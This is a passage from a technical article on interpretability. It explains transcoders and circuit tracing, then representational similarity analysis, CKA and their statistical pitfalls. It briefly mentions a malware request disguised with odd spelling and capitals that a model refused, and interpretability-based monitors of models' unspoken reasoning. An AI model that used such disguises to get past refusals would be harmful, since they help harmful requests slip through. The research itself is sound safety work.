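The gap between familiar and unfamiliar languages also depended on what the network was predicting. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and for reserved words such as "return". The most striking case was a head that Friedman and colleagues identified as part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies whatever came next. When they reduced this head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. The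 head evidently needed the discarded dimensions to find the right place, especially in languages it had not seen in training.

This fits the bracket results. A copy is most likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs when the answer depends on one precise lookup, and least likely when several nearby clues point to the same answer. But the simplified copies showed no discernible gap when Friedman and colleagues also tested transformers on one version of SCAN, the task of translating commands into actions. In that version, the network saw the verb "jump" only on its own in training and then had to use it in longer commands.

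All of these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggested that simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger errors.

### Replacing layers with sparse features

Interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic simplify transformer language models by replacing their multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Many of the units in these layers, called neurons, respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes their activations hard to interpret. The replacement is a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. The researchers hope each feature will have a recognisable meaning.

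The replacement, called a transcoder, learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace circuits, the small parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. A transcoder is more useful for finding algorithms than a sparse autoencoder because it replaces a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder rewrites a single hidden state as a sum of a few features.

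Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. In simplified notation,

a₍ℓ₎ = J(E₍ℓ₎ x₍ℓ₎)

ŷ₍ℓ₎ = D₍₁→ℓ₎ a₍₁₎ + D₍₂→ℓ₎ a₍₂₎ + … + D₍ℓ→ℓ₎ a₍ℓ₎

Here x₍ℓ₎ is the model's hidden state at layer ℓ, a₍ℓ₎ is the list of feature activations, and ŷ₍ℓ₎ is the prediction of the MLP layer's output y₍ℓ₎. E and D are tables of learned weights, and J sets a feature to zero unless its total passes a threshold. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ₍ℓ₎ and y₍ℓ₎, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. As with a tree or a formula, this trades fidelity against simplicity, but the penalty applies only to the features active at one time, so the total number can be large. The largest transcoders had ten million features for an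 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, but only around a hundred were active at each position.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with their largest transcoder, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

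The difficulty arises partly because errors accumulate. Every transcoder layer is trained on hidden states from the real model, but in the copy it receives hidden states altered by earlier errors. These differ from its training inputs even when the prompt is ordinary.

A surrogate that misses many of a model's features can make the model much worse while raising its average loss only slightly. In a forum comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting just one of the best sparse autoencoders then available usually made a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further improvement takes far more computing power as the loss falls.

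### What the error terms hold

Because the full copy often gives a different answer from the original model, Ameisen and colleagues built a corrected copy for each prompt they studied. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and added these differences to the copy as fixed error terms. They also fixed the attention weights and some scaling factors at their values in the original.

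The corrected copy is built to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the features describe the computation. The copy is useful because one feature's influence on another is just the first feature's activation times a connection weight, which lets the researchers graph the influences that lead from the prompt to the output.

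One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one from each of the last three words. Each path went through features for saying that word's first letter, and these fed into features for saying "DAG".

The error terms are also nodes in the graph, but they have no inputs and no known interpretation. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features, and the other 39% came from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share from the prompt was only 37%.

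Sometimes the errors hide nearly all of the model's computation. In one test, a request to write malware was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost all of the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They noted that the transcoder would be expected to do badly on such a prompt because it is unlike typical text. This is a problem for using the method to study unusual behaviour, since the explanation is most likely to be missing on unusual prompts.

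Fixing the attention weights leaves another hole. Consider this prompt:

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

The model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The model probably uses an induction mechanism, like the one in the code experiment, to find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the next word. This search happens in the attention weights, which are fixed in the corrected copy. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

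### Whether the copy works in the same way

The main problem, according to Ameisen and colleagues, is that a transcoder could reproduce every activation perfectly on its training data and still have learned a different function from the network's, one that fails on other inputs. They hoped that using varied training data and requiring the transcoder to match every layer, not only the output, would make this less likely.

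The cross-layer design also changes the order of the steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in the first layer, which simplified the graph. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If this interaction also happens in the original model, the simpler graph leaves it out.

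Interventions are a better check than matching outputs. The researchers deleted features on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between these effects and the influences in the graphs was 0.72, which suggests that the graphs are a reasonable guide to which features affect each other.

They also made matching changes to the corrected copy and the original. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but they grew further apart with each layer after that. Larger transcoders agreed with the original model's outputs more often but were worse at predicting the size of its response. A researcher who compared only outputs would have missed this decline.

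In the case studies, the interventions usually had the expected effects. But these tests were coarser than the graphs' predictions, which are about single features at particular layers. The researchers typically changed several related features together and reported the layer where the effect was largest.

### Work since circuit tracing

Groups at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended circuit tracing, according to an overview by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, the forum writer nuppal (2026) tried to fill the gap in explaining attention by replacing the attention layers of GPT-2, an older language model, as well as its MLP layers. Separate transcoders produce the queries and keys from about 10 to 20 active features per token, so a graph could in principle show why one word attends to another. But this gives the copy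 more parts whose errors can accumulate.

A more basic worry is that readable features may not come from anything the network learned. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, pointed out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They compared this to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Readable features, like the automata extracted from transformers, therefore need an untrained network as a control.

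Other researchers now doubt that a replacement is necessary. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed that researchers had misread the evidence that neurons are hopelessly tangled. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treated the two ends of each neuron's range separately, roughly 90% of the ends had one main job and 2–4% remained unexplained. The essay presents its proposal as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

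Some of the evidence for this view comes from another simplified copy. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model to zero, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. But that figure is an average, and the bracket and code experiments showed that a copy can do well on average while missing what the network needs for unfamiliar inputs. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) noted that one original reason for interpreting transformers was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations.

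In a more direct test, Tigges and colleagues used written descriptions of neurons to simulate the neurons' activations. The simulations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting those neurons. Neurons can also be useful without a full explanation of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained tools did, though the neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

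Neither approach has come close to fully explaining a large model. According to *Media Monitor*'s 2026 summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded to Cammarata by estimating that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

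Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team had historically tried to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because a full account has proved difficult and partly because it wanted to investigate misbehaviour in current models and monitor reasoning that models don't put into words. Translating internal activity directly into text has proved more tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

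## How representational similarity analysis works

RSA compares how two systems arrange the same inputs, meaning which inputs have similar hidden states and which have very different ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the network on each input and record the hidden state of one layer.
3. Compute the distance between the hidden states for every pair of inputs. These distances form the dissimilarity matrix.
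4. Correlate the matrix with another system's matrix, or a hypothesis's, over the same inputs.

The matrix is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so n inputs give n(n − 1)/2 useful distances. In an early application to artificial networks, Dwivedi and Roig (2019) used RSA to predict which trained network would be the best starting point for learning another task. In *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, they ran 500 images through 20 networks trained on different vision tasks, which gave 124,750 distances per network. For 16 of 17 tasks, the network RSA ranked first was among the five that worked best in practice.

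A researcher can build the matrix for a hypothesis without using a network. If the hypothesis is that a layer stores the length of a sentence, each entry in the matrix is the difference in length between two sentences.

### Choosing a distance

Let a and b be the hidden states for two inputs. Four distances are common:

| Distance | Formula | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … | a and b are equal |
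| Cosine | 1 − a · b / (length of a × length of b) | b is a positive multiple of a |
| Correlation | 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between a and b across units | b is a positive multiple of a, plus the same constant in every unit |
| Squared Mahalanobis | (a − b) S⁻¹ (a − b)ᵀ, where S is the covariance of the noise between units | a and b are equal |

The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in noisy directions, which is useful for brain recordings. A trained network normally produces the same hidden state each time it receives the same input, so there is no such noise to correct for.

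### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two small networks can compute it exactly with different hidden units. Both use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

- Network 1 has hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and outputs h₁ − 2h₂.
- Network 2 has hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and outputs h₁ + h₂.

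| Input | Hidden state of network 1 | Hidden state of network 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 11 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Correlation distance would be a bad choice here. In network 1, adding 1 to both units in the hidden state for 01 gives the hidden state for 11, so the correlation distance between the two states is 0 even though the inputs need different outputs. For 00, the correlation is undefined because both hidden units have the same activation.

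Squared Euclidean distances don't have this problem. The next table compares them with two hypotheses. Under "count the ones", the layer stores 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs, and under "store the parity", it stores 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is already the answer.

| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 | Count the ones | Store the parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00–01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00–10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
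| 00–11 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 01–10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 01–11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10–11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Correlating the matrices

A hypothesis often predicts which distances are larger but not by how much, so Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations. Spearman's correlation replaces each distance with its rank, gives tied distances their average rank, and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

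For network 1 the ranks are 2.5, 2.5, 6, 1, 4.5 and 4.5, and for the count they are 3.5, 3.5, 6, 1, 3.5 and 3.5. The average rank is 3.5 in both cases. Subtracting it, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives 12.5. The sums of squares are 16.5 and 12.5, so the correlation is

12.5 / √(16.5 × 12.5) = 0.87

(Dwivedi and Roig give a popular shortcut, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between two ranks and n is the number of distances. It is exact only without ties, and here it would give 0.89.)

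The same calculation gives −1 for network 2 and the count. Both networks have a correlation of 0 with the parity.

Ties can also distort comparisons between hypotheses. Nili and colleagues warn that Spearman's correlation may rate a simplified hypothesis with many ties above the true one, and they recommend Kendall's tau-a instead. Tau-a is the number of pairs of distances that the two matrices rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six distances form 15 pairs. The count hypothesis predicts an order for nine of them and ties for the other six, which add nothing to the score but still count in the total. Network 1's distances match the predicted order in all nine, so tau-a is 9/15, or 0.6.

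### What the correlations reveal

Network 1 has the same hidden state for 01 and 10, so that state encodes how many bits are 1 but not which. The second hidden unit is active only when both bits are 1, and the output step uses it to cancel the count of 2.

Network 2 instead has the same hidden state for 00 and 11, and its most distant pair is 01 and 10, because each hidden unit detects one of the two cases in which the bits differ. This reverses the order of distances that the count predicts, so the rank correlation is −1. A third hypothesis, that the layer stores the signed difference x₁ − x₂, fits better. It predicts squared distances of 1, 1, 0, 4, 1 and 1, and their rank correlation with network 2's distances is exactly 1.

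RSA thus separates two solutions that no test of outputs could, which it failed to do for the double-first and add-first networks.

Both hidden states contain the parity, since the output step recovers it with a simple weighted sum, yet the parity hypothesis has a correlation of 0 with both networks. The hypothesis predicts that 00 matches 11 and that 01 matches 10. In each network, one of these pairs matches and the other is further apart than any other pair, so the agreement and the disagreement cancel. In network 2, the matrix is the average of the parity matrix and the signed-difference matrix, so parity contributes half of every distance except 01–10, but the correlation is still 0. A low score therefore shows that a quantity doesn't explain the overall arrangement by itself, but the hidden state may still contain it.

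### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers who compare artificial networks often use CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Write the hidden states of the two systems as tables X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average from that column. Linear CKA is then

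CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator multiplies every unit of one system by every unit of the other across the inputs, and adds up the squares of the results. The denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1. For the two exclusive-or networks, the calculation is 0.125 / (2.56 × 1.12), or about 0.04.

CKA is a form of RSA, although its formula doesn't mention distances between inputs. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that one can compute the same value from two matrices of squared Euclidean distances. To do this, one centers each matrix so that every row and column sums to zero, then takes the cosine similarity of the two centered matrices (the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths).

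Leaving out the centering inflates the scores. Suppose one system puts three inputs at −1, 1 and 0 on a line, and another puts them at 1, 1 and −2. These positions are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between pairs of inputs are (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9), and their uncentered cosine similarity is 1/3. According to Williams, no arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower value.

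Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) arrived at CKA in a different way in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*. The entries of a dissimilarity matrix aren't independent, because an error in one hidden state affects every distance involving that state. Diedrichsen and colleagues worked out how the errors in the distances should correlate and corrected the cosine similarity for this correlation, a step called whitening. With ordinary squared distances, the corrected score is the same as linear CKA.

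CKA can also use a nonlinear measure of similarity between inputs, such as e^(−d/ℓ), where d is the squared distance between their representations and ℓ is a constant. This measure is close to zero for all large distances, so the score depends mostly on which inputs are close together. Kornblith and colleagues found that the nonlinear version usually gave similar results to the linear one.

### What each score ignores

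*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of more than thirty scores, explains that the choice of distance determines which changes a score will ignore. Later steps cannot detect a change that leaves the matrix unchanged. The table also includes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method. CCA finds a weighted sum of units in each system so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, repeats this for the remaining directions, and averages the squared correlations.

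| Change to one system's hidden states | Squared distances, rank correlation | Correlation distance, rank correlation | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Rotating or reflecting all hidden states | Ignores | Detects | Ignores | Ignores |
| Multiplying every activation by the same positive number | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
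| Adding the same list of numbers to every hidden state | Ignores | Detects | Ignores | Ignores |
| Multiplying a single unit | Detects, if the order of distances changes | Detects, if the order of distances changes | Detects | Ignores |

These differences have a large effect on the exclusive-or networks:

| Score | Network 1 and count | Network 1 and parity | Network 2 and count | Network 2 and parity | Network 1 and network 2 |
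|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman, squared distances | 0.87 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Uncentered cosine, squared distances | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Linear CKA | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

CCA gives parity a perfect score in both networks because some weighted sum of each network's units equals parity, no matter how little of the variance parity accounts for. The two networks have a CCA score of 0.5 with each other because they share one direction, parity, and differ in the other. CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance. In network 2, the signed difference accounts for two thirds of the variance and parity for one third, so parity's CKA score is middling. Reporting that two networks are "50% similar" or "4% similar" therefore means very little without naming the score used.

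The case for CCA, which ignores invertible linear changes (those that lose no information), is that the next layer can undo them by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against ignoring all such changes. The first applies when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such as 4,096 units and 1,000 images, and its hidden states are linearly independent. An invertible linear change can then turn them into any other set of independent hidden states, so a score that ignores all these changes must give every such layer the same result.

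Their second argument is that the sizes of different directions carry information. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions with a lot of variance, and networks trained from different random weights tend to agree on their largest directions. Rotations, by contrast, preserve all distances and, in the linear case, don't affect how training proceeds. In their tests, CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random weights, while the earlier scores failed.

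However, CKA depends on the scale of individual units. Making the second unit of network 1 ten times as active and its output weight a tenth as large would keep the network's answers the same, but would lower the network's CKA with the count from 0.98 to 0.68. The rank correlation would stay at 0.87. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes the same effect for duplicated units. More generally, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) explain in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, two networks have identical tables of dot products between hidden states only if a rotation or reflection relates those states. Some changes that preserve a network's function are neither rotations nor reflections, so they alter the table.

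### Few inputs and many units

The exclusive-or scores are exact because there are only four possible inputs. Usually a researcher has a sample, and CKA can then be badly wrong. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated tables of random numbers. If both have P units and N inputs, it simplifies to

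CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With 100 units and 10,000 inputs, the inflation is 0.01. With 4,096 units and 500 inputs, an ordinary setup for a language model experiment, it is 0.89. Real hidden states usually vary in fewer directions than they have units, so the inflation should be smaller, but a raw score of 0.9 from such an experiment may still mean little.

The error comes from comparing inputs with themselves. The dot product of a hidden state with itself is always positive, and with many random units it is much larger than the dot products between different inputs' hidden states. Every input is therefore most similar to itself in both systems, which inflates the measured similarity between them. Debiased CKA removes this contribution, so it can be slightly negative.

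Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with human brain scans and magnetic recordings of brain activity. They also shuffled the brain data so that responses no longer matched the images. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for the scans and not at all for the magnetic recordings, so almost all of the apparent similarity had nothing to do with the images. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. For correctly matched data, it showed slight similarity for the scans and none for the magnetic recordings.

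Shuffling is an easy control to run for any comparison, but it doesn't replace an untrained network as a control. An untrained network's random weights preserve some of the similarities among the inputs, and shuffling destroys those too.

Recording only some of the units causes the opposite error. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that debiased CKA is then too low by a factor of about

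1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded units, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective numbers of directions in which the full systems vary. If two perfectly matched systems each vary equally in 300 directions and the researcher records 200 units from each, they score about 0.40. Chun and colleagues devised an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. The problem mainly affects comparisons with brains, since a researcher can record every unit of an artificial network. It also arises in artificial networks if the researcher keeps only a random subset of units to save memory.

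### Cross-validated distances

Noise makes measured distances too large. Even if two stimuli evoke the same brain activity, noisy measurements of it will differ. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that the expected squared distance equals the true squared distance plus the variance of the measured difference divided by the number of repetitions.

Cross-validation removes this error by never multiplying a measurement by itself. Suppose the true difference between two stimuli is zero in both of two channels, but the measured differences are (1, −1) in the first run and (1, 1) in the second. The ordinary method averages them to get (1, 0), whose squared length is 1. The cross-validated method multiplies the runs together, 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1, and gets 0. With more runs, it averages over all pairs of different runs. The result is correct on average but varies more than the ordinary estimate, with twice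 the variance when the true distance is zero and there are only two runs. Single estimates can be negative, and researchers should keep the negative values because replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back.

Errors in the distances can distort a correlation if they are uneven, whereas adding the same amount to every distance leaves it unchanged. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated pure noise for four conditions, with a slight correlation (0.15) between the noise in neighbouring conditions, as can happen when an experimenter always presents them in the same order. They compared two hypotheses, both false. The first grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the second grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Ordinary distances fit the first hypothesis better in about 77% of simulations, while cross-validated distances fit each one better half of the time.

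A similar problem arises in artificial networks when an entry in the matrix compares groups of inputs, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects. Each group's average hidden state depends on which sentences the researcher picked, and a group with fewer sentences will seem further from all the others. Splitting the sentences into independent halves and multiplying the differences between group averages across the halves fixes this in the same way.

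### Noise ceilings

Even a perfect hypothesis can't reach a score of 1 if the matrices it has to match differ among themselves. The noise ceiling estimates the best score possible. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis*, which compared brain recordings across sessions, computed a lower estimate of the ceiling as

C = (1/D) · Σ similarity(r_d, average of the other matrices)

where r_d is one of D measured matrices and the sum runs over all of them. *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* also computed an upper estimate, which compares each person's matrix with the average of everyone's, including that person's own.

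For artificial networks, the natural equivalent of a person is a training run with its own random starting weights. If ten such networks have a lower ceiling of 0.6, a hypothesis that scores 0.58 captures nearly everything the networks have in common. It may still miss what is particular to each one. If different runs learn different algorithms, as with the two exclusive-or networks, the average matrix may describe none of them. Looking at the individual correlations first would reveal these differences.

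The arrangement can be spread unevenly across a layer even when the ceiling is high. *Geometric Stability* (2026) proposes checking for this separately by splitting one network's units into halves and measuring how well the halves' matrices agree.

### Generalising to new inputs and new networks

A hundred inputs give 4,950 distances, but these aren't independent, and a standard significance test that assumes they are will greatly overstate the significance of the correlation. A randomization test avoids this by shuffling the labels of the inputs and recomputing the correlation many times. The four inputs in the exclusive-or example are too few for this test to provide strong evidence. Four of their 24 possible orders leave the count matrix unchanged, because swapping 01 with 10, or 00 with 11, doesn't affect it. One shuffle in six therefore matches network 1 as well as the true order does.

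Researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how much a score would vary with a different sample of inputs, repeatedly drawing inputs from the existing set with replacement. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) leave out the distances between copies of the same input, because these are zero in every system. To make a claim about a whole kind of network, researchers also have to allow for new training runs, and the obvious approach is to resample inputs and networks together.

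Schütt and colleagues found that this counts some of the variance three times. Suppose the choice of networks contributes a variance of 1, the choice of inputs 2, and noise (including any interaction between the two) 3. The true total is 6. Resampling only networks gives 1 + 3 = 4, resampling only inputs gives 2 + 3 = 5, and resampling both gives 1 + 2 + 3 × 3 = 12. Their correction is

corrected variance = 2 × (networks only + inputs only) − both

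which here is 2 × (4 + 5) − 12 = 6. The uncorrected version is safe but wasteful, because it can hide real differences between hypotheses. They checked the correction on simulated data with a known answer and on real recordings from mice and humans.

Some hypotheses have adjustable weights. For example, the hypothesis that the layer stores the signed difference and the parity in unknown proportions fits network 2 perfectly when the two weights are equal. But a hypothesis with enough free weights could fit almost any matrix, so Schütt and colleagues fit the weights on some of the inputs and subjects and score the hypothesis on held-out inputs and subjects. This takes at least six inputs, because two inputs give only one distance, so each half needs three.

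### The rsatoolbox

These methods are available in rsatoolbox, an open-source Python package that succeeds the Matlab toolbox by Nili and colleagues. It computes and compares the matrices, fits hypotheses with adjustable weights, and runs the corrected bootstrap with cross-validation inside it. Its charts show each hypothesis's score against the noise ceiling and mark which differences are statistically significant.

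The right settings depend on what the hypothesis predicts. If it predicts the distances up to a common scale, the developers recommend a whitened score, and the toolbox includes linear CKA as one of these. If it predicts only the order of the distances, they recommend ρₐ, the average Spearman correlation when ties are broken at random. ρₐ treats ties as Kendall's tau-a does but is much faster to compute. For network 1 and the count, ρₐ is 0.71, compared with 0.87 for the usual Spearman correlation.

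The toolbox doesn't correct for testing a hypothesis in many places. Someone who compares a hypothesis with all 40 layers of a network and reports the best match will find a fairly good one by luck. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) points out the same danger for brain regions. Neighbouring layers also have similar hidden states, so the 40 tests aren't independent. One remedy is to repeatedly shuffle the input labels, record the best score across all layers each time, and require the real best score to exceed nearly all of the shuffled best scores.

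## Does a similarity score pick out the right algorithm?

A researcher with two candidate algorithms for a network can compute a similarity score for each and choose the one with the higher score. The only direct way to test this method's reliability is to try it on systems whose algorithm or design the researcher already knows.

### Two theories that predict the same choices

*Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation* (Mack, Preston and Love, 2013) used internal states to choose between two theories of how people sort objects into categories. According to exemplar theory, people remember individual members of each category and compare a new object with all of them. According to prototype theory, they compare it with one typical member of each category. More than thirty years of debate had not settled which was right.

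The theories can agree on every choice and still differ internally. For example, suppose objects differ only in size. The remembered members of category A have sizes 0 and 4, and those of category B have sizes 10 and 14, so the prototypes are 2 and 12. The similarity of two objects is e^(−difference in size), and people choose each category with probability proportional to the new object's total similarity to it.

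| Size of new object | Chance of choosing A under either theory | Total similarity to all remembered members | Total similarity to both prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99% | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| 2 | over 99% | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The choices are practically the same, but the theories disagree about which object is more similar to what the person has stored.

Mack and colleagues looked for this total similarity in brain scans. Twenty people learned to categorise nine objects, then categorised those nine and seven new ones in the scanner. The exemplar and prototype models both fitted the choices well, and only one participant's choices favoured one model over the other. The researchers then trained a decoder to predict each model's total similarity from patterns of brain activity. On data left out of the training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the exemplar model's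 values and 0.46 with the prototype model's. On their main measure, mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), the brain data favoured the exemplar model for 13 participants and the prototype model for one, with six tied.

Mack and colleagues had first checked the method on simulated scans, in which 5% of the measurements followed one of the models and the rest were noise. The mutual information for the exemplar model was 3.06 when that model had generated the data and 0.01 when the prototype model had. For the prototype model, it was 2.76 when that model had generated the data and 0.07 when the exemplar model had. So the method can identify the right model if it is one of the two, but they acknowledged that their result was relative to the models, task and data they had chosen.

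### Known networks in place of the brain

Nobody can check the exemplar result against the brain's real algorithm. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, avoided this problem by replacing the brain with artificial networks of known design. They started with Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from monkey visual cortex. Networks with very different designs get almost the same score, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in three of the four brain areas. Either the designs model the brain equally well, or some are better and the scores don't show it.

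Han and colleagues used six image-recognition networks. Three were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image. The others were a recurrent network called CORnet-S, a transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining information across parts of the image and across features. Each network in turn stood in for the brain, and all six designs were candidate models of it. The correct candidate had the same design and training data as the network under study but different random starting weights, except for the MLP-Mixer, whose correct candidate was an exact copy.

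The first score they tested was linear prediction. They fitted weighted sums of a candidate's units to predict each unit in the network under study, then took the median correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The correct design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers of the convolutional networks VGG11 and ResNet18 and of CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S scored highest, so a researcher using this score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 had recurrent connections.

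A good score is also hard to define. The convolutional network AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings at least as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. A candidate with exactly the right design may therefore score no higher than one that is at best a rough model of the brain.

CKA did better, ranking the correct design first for every network tested. But the correct design's lead was sometimes small, even for the MLP-Mixer, which was compared with an exact copy of itself. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 3,000 units per layer of the network under study, to imitate the incomplete recordings available from brains. The lead grew when they included all the units.

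The lead also depended on the images. Han and colleagues measured it with an identifiability index:

(score of the correct design − average score of the wrong ones) / (score of the correct design + average score of the wrong ones)

If the correct design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. The index was higher for photographs and pictures of synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise. Photographs collected from the web worked at least as well as those from ImageNet, which the networks had trained on.

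Han and colleagues concluded that images that are more natural are better for telling networks apart. That may be right, but they used only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each other type, and they used CKA without the correction for bias. By Murphy and colleagues' formula, two unrelated tables of random numbers with 3,000 units each would score about 0.96 on 135 inputs and 0.48 on 3,200. The small number of texture and noise images may therefore explain part of the difference between image types.

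No candidate model will match a brain in every detail, so researchers usually ask broader questions, such as whether the brain uses something like attention. Han and colleagues tested whether similarity scores can answer this kind of question by comparing target networks with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, leaving out the target's exact design. The two groups' scores overlapped in almost all layers, and in 15 layers across three networks, their average CKA scores did not differ significantly. A researcher who compared the target with only one network of each type could easily have picked the wrong type.

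### Six algorithms for one task

Different network designs can carry out the same algorithm, and the two exclusive-or networks had the same design but worked differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tested whether similarity can identify the algorithm rather than the design.

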